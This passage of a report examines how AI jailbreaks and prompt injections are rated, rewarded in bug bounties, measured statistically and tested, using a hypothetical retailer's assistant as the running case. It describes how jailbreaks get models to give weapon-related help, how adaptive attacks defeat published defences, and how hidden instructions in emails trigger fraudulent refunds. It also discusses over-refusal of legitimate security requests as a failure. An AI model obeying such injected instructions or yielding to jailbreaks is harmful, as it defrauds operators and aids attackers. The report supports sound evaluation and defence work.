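Both jailbreaks are security failures under the guardrail argument. This gives the retailer a good reason to investigate the first one, because the same method might also work for the nerve agent. But the argument doesn't help the retailer decide which to repair first, and treating every jailbreak as an emergency would leave a company little time for other work.

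Under the added-gain argument, the nerve agent ranks first, as almost anyone would expect. But this ranking depends on whatever text the tester happened to obtain. Someone would have to try the cleaning-products jailbreak on dangerous questions to find out whether it also works on them. Web search is also a crude baseline, because a novice might need months to find and assemble twenty public facts that a model could put in order in a minute.

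The objection about policy fails when the potential harm is grave. If the retailer had no rule or safeguard about chemicals, the assistant might explain the missing step to anyone who asked, without a jailbreak, and the danger would be greater. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a flaw as conditions that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy". A retailer that never mentioned nerve agents presumably still has an implicit policy against its assistant helping to make them.

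The two main arguments are compatible if the retailer uses them for different decisions. It can record every jailbreak as a failed guardrail, then use the attacker's likely gain to decide how urgently to respond.

### Two cases from 2026 and a severity scale

Events have supported Qi and colleagues' prediction that the stakes would rise. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a jailbreak. Willison noted that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests, while a narrow one depends on a particular question or context. The government and Anthropic evidently disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later announced that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

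*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. This is evidence that jailbreaks have commercial value to attackers. Measuring how much the tool helped Trim's customers would require comparing what they achieved with what they could have done using free tools.

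According to Quartz, Anthropic concluded from the suspension that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. It began working on a common rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. SecurityBrief UK describes the draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It uses four measures:

- capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak gives attackers beyond public tools and sources
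- the breadth of that gain
- how easily attackers could turn the jailbreak into a weapon
- how easily they could discover it

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a similar system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software.

These scales rate capability gain by degree and also account for how broadly a jailbreak works. The reply about cleaning products gives an attacker nothing, but if the same jailbreak worked for every forbidden question, its rating should reflect the most dangerous answer it could obtain. The rater therefore needs to test the jailbreak on more than the question in the original report.

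### What companies pay for

Most companies that have a rule about jailbreaks exclude them from their bounties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Of these companies, 96 had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, compared with all nine that mentioned improper access to data and 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection.

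Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws lacked demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the results were hard to reproduce. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the "user's own session" and because preventing them completely may be infeasible.

The first reason applies to the cleaning products but not to the nerve agent, whose victims would be people outside the session. The second is a reason not to expect perfect guardrails, but some are much stronger than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards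 of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Google could probably make jailbreaks much more expensive even if it can't eliminate them.

Google's current rules date from October 2025, when it launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws. SecurityWeek reported that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues were out of scope, though Google still wanted to hear about them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, users should report content problems through the tools inside each product. Longpre and colleagues, however, found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and excludes only content violations. Google probably accepts injections that compromise data or accounts and rejects those that only change what a model writes.

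Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to complement its existing security bounty, and in July it turned a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for similar findings. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reported OpenAI's new maximum for ordinary security flaws in November.

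| Programme or rules | Accepts | Excludes | Sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Security and abuse flaws in AI products, for up to $30,000 | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and at least some prompt injections | Content problems, to reporting tools in its products |
| Microsoft, severity classification (as of June 2026) | Injections, rated by their effect; some content problems, without a rating | Extraction of a service's hidden instructions | Child sexual abuse material, to separate reporting tools |
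| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, other harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content policy with no demonstrable impact | Access beyond a user's permissions, to the security bounty |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty (November 2026) | Security vulnerabilities, for up to $172,000 | Safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities | Those risks, to the safety bounty |
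| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, for $50,000 | Models other than those named in the rules | Other findings, to the safety and security bounties |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (as of May 2026) | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats, for up to $35,000 | Jailbreaks that reveal little harmful information | Technical flaws such as SQL injection, to its security reporting channel |

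The general bounties mostly follow the added-gain argument. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Microsoft considers content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only if it contains information that isn't readily available to the public. But its malicious-use category also covers content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, so it could include the novice's twenty assembled facts.

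The biological programmes also consider a jailbreak's reach. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier programme that paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI has doubled its reward for a biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Both companies therefore treat a small class of jailbreaks much as they treat security vulnerabilities. According to Quartz, Anthropic also planned a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

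Microsoft's rules would put the retailer's failures in different categories. If a hidden instruction made the assistant disclose another customer's data, the flaw would be "critical" if no one had to click anything and "important" if someone did. Microsoft lists insults and unequal treatment of groups as content problems but gives them no severity rating. Kevin Liu's extraction of Bing Chat's hidden instructions would not count as a vulnerability.

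### Why the reporting system for software fits poorly

A serious flaw in a software product often gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of individual flaws. The maker changes the faulty code and releases a new version, and customers can check whether they have installed it. Jailbreaks fit this procedure poorly for several reasons.

Developers usually can't repair a jailbreak with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues write that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent more than a decade studying altered images that fool image classifiers and have made little progress in preventing them. A developer can retrain a language model or add a filter, but the filter may also stop honest users. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's wider "safety margin" can block harmless prompts when the filters can't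 tell whether a request is safe.

Results also vary from one attempt to the next. If a jailbreak works 10 per cent of the time, a company that tries it five times has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and might close the report as mistaken. OpenAI's safety bounty requires prompt injections against agents to work at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating chance results, but a fraudster could send an injection with a 10 per cent success rate to 1,000 assistants and expect to hijack about 100.

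Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can usually report it to the product's maker. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so the person who finds it may have to contact each developer separately.

Sinha and colleagues propose borrowing a distinction from software security. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness, such as SQL injection, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular cases, such as an SQL injection flaw in one company's booking software. An attack method that developers can't fully prevent would be like a CWE entry, and each specific use of it would be like a CVE entry. A developer could then close one case without suggesting that the whole type had been fixed.

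The difficulty is deciding what counts as one case. If testers can reword a jailbreak in fifty ways, fifty entries would be useless, but a single entry might not show that the developer had blocked only some of the wordings. The retailer could keep one entry for each type of jailbreak in each version of its assistant, and record the success rate across a range of wordings. It would close the entry when that rate fell below an agreed limit.

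Security specialists have dealt with flaws they can't completely fix before. Sinha and colleagues describe Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, as generally unpatchable. The industry fixes specific exploits where it can, makes attacks harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence. For the retailer, limits on refunds and on access to customer records would be one such layer.

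The comparison with Spectre supports this response, but it is a poor guide to how much harm jailbreaks can do. Spectre lets attackers read data they shouldn't see, whereas the harm from a jailbreak depends on the model's knowledge and capabilities, so the same type of jailbreak could become more dangerous with each new model. But developers replace models much faster than people replace computers, which gives them more opportunities to change the design. Sinha and colleagues also point out that AI systems are not yet tied to insecure older technology the way the internet is tied to an insecure routing protocol.

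### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that DEF CON held in August 2024 for AI flaws of all kinds, including many that a security bounty would reject. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to refuse harmful requests. They submitted 200 reports over two days. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

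Each report had to show that the system contradicted its *model card*, a public document describing what the model was for and how it should perform. The judges also asked whether the flaw was important and whether the evidence supported it. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Like garak's developers, McGregor and colleagues judge failure against a stated intent. They made the card's claims unachievable to give participants plenty to disprove, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how unsafe OLMo was in ordinary use.

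Most participants attacked the filter, and many submitted a single jailbreak that had worked once. One working exploit is often enough to prove a software vulnerability, but the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes fail. They also found harm difficult to judge, since a user might want the information for a good reason and some content is illegal in one country but celebrated in another.

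On the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and $500 awards for systematic failures. But participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer. After several discussions with the judges, he produced broader evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, bringing his total to $2,350.

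The exercise suggests that hackers can learn to document jailbreaks as systematic failures, and that small rewards can keep them interested while they learn. But they had a lot of help, and McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed if the judges couldn't have talked to participants in person. A company receiving reports from around the world usually can't do that.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed without a jailbreak that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card had seemed to support this use, and the panel revised the card to exclude it. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to reduce harm among responsible users, but OLMo could still mislead anyone who hadn't read the card. If a flaw is defined as a failure to behave as documented, a developer can resolve it by claiming less in the documentation, without changing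 the model.

### Whether sharing reports leads to faster fixes

The strongest practical reason to handle jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities is that one report could help several developers. This seems to happen rarely. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Eight of the 12 systems involved some coordination with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, so a researcher who wanted to warn several companies had to describe the same flaw repeatedly.

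FLARE-AI, a system by Longpre and colleagues, lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It builds on a 2025 paper about flaw reports from outsiders, by Longpre and other researchers, which found that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. It also follows that paper in accepting flaws of every kind. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the later questions depend on the answers. The retailer's unequal refunds and a jailbreak could therefore go through the same form without anyone having to call both of them vulnerabilities.

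Confidentiality rules may limit this kind of sharing. Anthropic forbids participants in its jailbreak bounty from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without its permission. A participant who found that a jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model would therefore need Anthropic's consent to report it to that competitor. OpenAI's biological bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak could help someone seeking a biological weapon, but a confidential warning to another developer is much less risky.

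Reporting a jailbreak to a developer also doesn't guarantee a fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher, together with members of the security coordination centre CERT, described ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes, though this is one person's allegation. A public record of when developers received reports and how they responded would make such claims easier to check.

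Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or improves coordination. A simple comparison of shared and unshared reports would be misleading, because researchers probably share the most serious jailbreaks most widely, and developers would fix those quickly anyway.

A fairer test would use, say, 60 less serious jailbreaks that each work on models from three developers. For 30 of them, chosen at random, all three developers would receive the report immediately. For the other 30, one developer would receive it immediately and the other two a month later. Testers would try each jailbreak every week, in several wordings, because a developer might block the original prompt and leave the weakness in place. If success rates fell sooner for the jailbreaks reported to all three developers immediately, there would be a good case for a shared system like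 the one for software. If they didn't, developers might be right to deal with most jailbreaks through their own general improvements. Dangerous jailbreaks should stay out of the experiment and go to every affected developer immediately.

A second test would help settle the argument about trivial jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic already have fixed challenges for measuring whether a jailbreak reveals dangerous biological information. They could use these to test a random sample of the jailbreaks that their general bounties reject for producing only rude or easily found text. If many of them revealed dangerous information, the companies would be rejecting early warnings of serious failures. If almost none did, excluding them would be a sensible way to save time.

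## What failure rates and successful attacks each prove

Suppose two testers examine the retailer's assistant. One sends it 300 ordinary customer emails and finds no failures. The other spends a week perfecting a single email and gets a refund she isn't owed. Both results can be correct, because the first tester measured how the assistant usually behaves and the second looked for the worst it can do.

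### Average loss and worst-case loss

An input *x* to the assistant causes a loss L(*x*), such as the money wrongly refunded in response to one email. Safety evaluators usually estimate the expected loss, E[L(*x*)], which is the average loss over all inputs, weighted by how likely the assistant is to receive each one. If every failure counts as 1 and every acceptable reply as 0, the expected loss is the failure rate. Security assessors look for max L(*x*), the largest loss an attacker can cause with any input they can send.

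If one odd phrase makes the assistant pay out £1,000, and honest customers use it by chance once in a million emails, the expected loss is a tenth of a penny per email, but the worst-case loss is £1,000. A fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every email he sends. As Qi and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs by accident one time in a million might occur every time for an attacker who controls the input. Past rates of accidental failure are therefore a poor guide to future attacks.

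The same difference affects how developers build defences. To reduce accidents, they typically collect a large set of bad requests and train the model to fail less often on requests like those. Defending against attackers is a *minimax* problem, in which the developer tries to minimise a loss that attackers try to maximise. Attackers can respond to each new defence, so a fixed set of requests soon stops representing what they will do.

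A run of ordinary emails without a failure puts an upper limit on the average failure rate. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it did. A failed attack proves much less, because a more skilful or patient attacker might succeed.

### What 300 clean tests prove

If the assistant really failed on 1 per cent of emails, the chance of 300 acceptable replies in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make such a clean run even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.)

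Even if the failure rate is at most 1%, a retailer that receives 10,000 emails a month could have 100 failures a month. To show by this method that failures are rarer than one in a million, the retailer would need about three million tests with no failures.

The bound also holds only for the kind of inputs the testers sampled. If they randomly sampled their 300 emails from June, the result may not apply to the Christmas rush, when customers are angrier and parcels arrive later. It doesn't apply to the fraudster's email, because he chooses his words to make the assistant fail.

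Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of small tests. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a forbidden answer, they estimated the probability *p* that it would do so. A query that a model refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of working. From these probabilities they defined two measures for a set of *n* queries:

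- the worst-query risk, max *pᵢ*, which is the success probability of the most dangerous query
- the aggregate risk, 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), which is the chance of at least one forbidden answer if the model answers every query once

Even without an attacker, the chance of at least one dangerous reply rises with the number of emails a model processes. If each of 100,000 emails has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a reply, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

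Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They fitted a line to the ten highest (on a suitable scale) and extended it to much larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but with a forecast of 1 per cent, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

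The method brings average-case testing closer to the worst case but does not reach it. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt to the model's replies. Both assumptions fail if, for example, a fraudster rewrites his email in response to each refusal.

### What a 2 per cent success rate means to an attacker

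Suppose a fraudster's email gets him a refund 2 per cent of the time. If he sends it 100 times and each try is independent, he has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one refund (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A 2 per cent failure rate might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy replies to honest customers, but it offers little protection against someone who can keep trying for free.

The company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the success rate per attempt in the November 2026 challenge ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 for a 95 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and about 25 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. GPT-6.1 Terra can still be broken, but an attack would take longer, which gives the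 operator more time to notice it.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The competition's 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Yet about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged more than 130 successes each. Some people probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must matter too, and someone who finds a working method can reuse it. The retailer should therefore worry more about the most skilled fraudster than the typical one, especially if that person sells the method to others.

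Researchers comparing attacks also have to give each one the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one, both against the model Llama 2 13B. The study collected 392 replies to each harmful question with the new method and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but collected only one reply with the older method. With a 1 per cent chance of success per reply, an attacker would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392, so the comparison did not show that the new method was better.

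Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B, a smaller model, 160 supposedly harmful questions without any jailbreak. They asked each question 50 times in its original wording, with a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 per cent of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness can therefore come from trying many times.

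### Why bias needs a comparison

Suppose the retailer reviews 1,000 refund requests from each of two ethnic groups and finds that the assistant granted 90 per cent of one group's requests and 86 per cent of the other's. The measure of bias is the difference between the two averages, 4 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be chance. The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,000), or about 1.45 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. Because the interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 requests from each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −5 to 13 points, and the retailer couldn't tell whether there was any difference.

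A single transcript could not show this gap, because even the worst refusal might come from the group that did better overall.

The interval allows for chance but not for other explanations of the gap. For example, one group might have bought more items that the retailer doesn't refund. Testers can rule this out by sending the same complaints under different names. The second group's requests failed 14 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the first. Testers can describe this as a gap of four percentage points or as a 40 per cent higher failure rate, though the first description makes it sound smaller.

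### The measure each failure needs

| Failure | Main measure | What the retailer would report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Average failure rate in ordinary use, with a separate search for attacks that provoke it | Abusive replies per 1,000 typical complaints, and the worst reply a tester could obtain |
| Bias | Difference between groups | The gap in refunds, with its interval and the number of cases |
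| Data leakage | Average rate for accidents and the worst case for attacks | How often the assistant mixes up customers, and the most data a tester could extract |
| Prompt injection | Worst case | The most damaging action a tester could trigger, and how many tries it took |

For harmful content, testers should usually measure the average failure rate, because many small harms to ordinary customers add up. But when content is so dangerous that a single reply matters, such as a missing step in making a nerve agent, they should search for the worst case, as they would for a prompt injection.

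Assessing leaks requires both failure rates and attack tests, because the risks from accidents and attacks have to be estimated differently. If the assistant confuses two orders once in 50,000 emails, the retailer can estimate how many customers that will affect. But if an attacker can make it read out the whole customer list, how often it leaks data in ordinary emails is irrelevant.

A success rate for injections is still worth reporting because it helps the retailer estimate how long an attack would take. But once one refund has confirmed a weakness, the retailer doesn't need to wait for a precise rate before repairing it.

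### Defences that fail against adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence by running a fixed list of old attacks against it and reporting how few succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked how reliable such results are by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with methods that could adapt to each defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

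An adaptive attacker tries some prompts, sees how well they work and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this process in several ways and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences they tested failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of these defences aimed to keep a model's attention on its user's request. Success rates against them were as low as 1 per cent for a standard set of fixed attacks, but rose above 95 per cent for both when the attacker used an adaptive search.

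On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so these figures don't come from a detector's mistakes.

The study is strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to how well new ones will work. It doesn't show that every fraudster can break these defences. The researchers used a lot of computing power, and in some tests their attacking program could see a filter's confidence that each prompt was an attack. The retailer's fraudster would usually see only whether he got his refund. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker would need, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

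Surviving such a test would not prove a defence secure either. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If skilled people who know how the retailer's email filter works spend a month attacking it and get nothing, the retailer has some reason to trust it. How much depends on how hard they tried, so a report of a failed attack should give the attackers' time, budget and knowledge of the system.

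### How detector error shifts the result

Most large tests rely on an automatic detector, and its mistakes change the reported rate in a way that testers can calculate. Let *t* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the detector catches, and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate *r* is then, on average:

r = s × t + f × (1 − t)

The detector that reported 2.6 per cent abusive replies when the true rate was 2 per cent had an *s* of 80 per cent and an *f* of 1 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent, it would report only 16.8 per cent. When the true rate is below about 4.8 per cent, the detector overstates it, because the acceptable replies it flags by mistake outnumber the abusive replies it misses. Above that rate, the fifth of abusive replies it misses is the larger error, so it reports too low a rate.

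Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation:

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the retailer, (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) gives the true rate of 2 per cent. To estimate *s* and *f*, the testers first need people to label a sample of replies that the detector has also judged. This sample adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the margin of error. In one of their examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human labels, however many replies the detector judged. That interval is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 2 per cent, so measuring rare failures requires either many more labels or a much better detector.

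The correction also fails if the detector makes mistakes at different rates in the real test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each break 50 per cent of the time. A detector judges 80 per cent of the replies from each system correctly, yet it reports an attack success rate of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. This can happen if it catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of acceptable replies from the first system, but catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of acceptable replies from the second. Readers would wrongly think the first system was safer. Something similar happened with the model Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of replying safely that two detectors often mistook for harm.

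Attacks make detectors even less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, about 22 per cent. Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, on average, at telling the harmful replies from the harmless ones. These judges would score higher on an ordinary test, which would also include replies that the first judge had passed as safe, including many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate.

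Repeated attempts make it more likely that a detector's mistake will be counted as a successful attack. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, an attacker who collects 100 harmless replies has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such mistakes inflated the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each question.

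The researchers correct a reported rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. For the retailer, that share is 16 out of 26, which lowers the rate from 2.6 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The corrected rate is too low, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add the four abusive replies the detector missed. The correction is still a sensible check on a dramatic claim. A single serious attack is easier to check, because someone can read the reply or see whether the money left the account.

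### Scale AI's test and the cost of refusing

A detector also needs a definition of failure, which can be hard to write in cybersecurity. For example, a port scanner finds the open connections on a network, which can help a security team close them or a criminal get in.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on six models. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation if a reply was geared towards attack and specific enough to act on. The model with the most violations, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, produced them on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent.

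The gap between 44 per cent and less than 1 per cent is too large to be explained by ordinary detector error, though the judge may have been less accurate on some models than on others. But the result is an average over Scale's prompts, not a worst case. A rate just under 1 per cent would still mean up to 18 violations, and an attacker needs only one that suits his purpose. Each prompt was also a single message, while Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

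People who grade conversations for Scale score the request before the reply, using only the prompt, because a dangerous reply can make a request look more malicious than it is, and a harmless one can make it look more innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working attack code only has to choose a target, while one who gets an explanation of the attack still has to write the code.

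The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. A test that scored only the reply would rate both cases the same, and one that scored only the topic would count a useful explanation of ransomware as a failure.

Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and refusing them does little to stop criminals, who can turn to a more permissive model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that follows the same principle. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

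For the same reason, the retailer needs to report wrongful refusals alongside its other failure rates. A single combined score is less informative, because someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, which is reasonable for the serious harms in its index but might not suit the retailer.

### Whether benchmarks are worth running

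The results on adaptive attacks support the objection to benchmarks raised by garak's developers, Derczynski and colleagues. They argue that a fixed set of prompts loses value over time, which they call "dataset rot", and that a benchmark presupposes that testers already know which weaknesses they are looking for and how to trigger them.

But the retailer still needs comparable figures for some decisions, such as choosing between two models or checking whether last night's update made its assistant worse. A tester who finds a new attack on one model or version can't make either comparison without trying the attack on the other.

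Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so they stay out of training data, and it finds new attacks through its competitions. This slows the benchmark's decline, but outsiders can't check whether the private questions are any good. That matters because Chouldechova and colleagues found serious faults in a public set, where only one of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly did so. A high "attack success rate" on the other nine may show only that the model answered reasonable questions.

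A benchmark also compares models only on the risks it covers. Artificial Analysis left bias and data privacy out of the first version of its index because the right answer in those areas depends more on judgement or context. A retailer that used this index to choose a model would not learn whether the model handles refunds unequally or leaks customers' addresses.

The retailer can get most of the benefit by testing every version of the assistant on the same set of, say, 300 attack emails, with the same number of tries and the same detector. If 12 emails succeed against the old version and 30 against the new one, the new version is probably less secure and the retailer should delay the update. If the number falls from 30 to 12, the assistant may have become more secure, or its developers may have trained it on those emails, and someone would have to write new attacks to find out which.

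## Testing the model alone or the whole system

A novelist, a hospital and the retailer could all build on the same language model. If the model tends to be abusive, all three may see abuse, but only the retailer risks a stolen refund, because only it has given the model a refund tool. Safety evaluators often test the bare model, while security assessors usually test the finished product, so the two groups can disagree about a risk without either making a mistake.

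Testers can score a model alone for abuse by sending it angry complaints, or for bias by changing the names on them. A score for prompt injection is much harder to interpret, because the same failure rate can lead to different losses depending on what the system lets the model do. Suppose a fraudster sends a retailer's assistant 100 emails, each with a hidden order to refund £200, and the model obeys 30 of them. If the assistant can only draft replies for an employee to check, the retailer probably loses nothing. If it can issue refunds of any size, the retailer loses £6,000. If refunds above £50 need an employee's approval, a fraudster who learns this will ask for £50 each time and take £1,500.

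The result also depends on any filters and on who or what reads the output. An employee may ignore a strange link in a draft reply, but another program might open it automatically.

### Microsoft's experience with models and products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations, some on models alone and others on products built around them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting with the harm that could occur in a particular product and working backwards to how someone could cause it. The model's abilities still matter, since encoded instructions won't work on a small model that can't decode them.

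The team found that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the surrounding software will probably miss serious weaknesses. In one operation, the testers extracted private user data by combining several prompt injections with the product's ability to run code. The paper also describes a flaw that outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Someone who intercepted the encrypted replies could partly reconstruct them from the lengths of the tokens. No test of the model's answers could have revealed this flaw, because it was not in the model.

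Other operations needed only a model, such as a test for gender bias in an image generator. Imitating an average user, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately tries to get it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

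These are one company's accounts of its own work. They show that both kinds of weakness exist, but Microsoft did not test the same products both ways and count the weaknesses each method missed.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* goes further and argues that current practice focuses too much on models. It proposes testing the model and also examining the system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At retirement, for example, the retailer's testers would check what happened to customer records in old backups. The paper does not test this programme, and it acknowledges that some cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

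### A prompt injection test from start to finish

OWASP AI Exchange publishes a nine-step procedure for testing a complete system for prompt injection. The retailer's testers would start with a collection of known attacks, check that it covered the main types, and set aside any whose results the retailer could accept, which might include getting the assistant to write a silly limerick.

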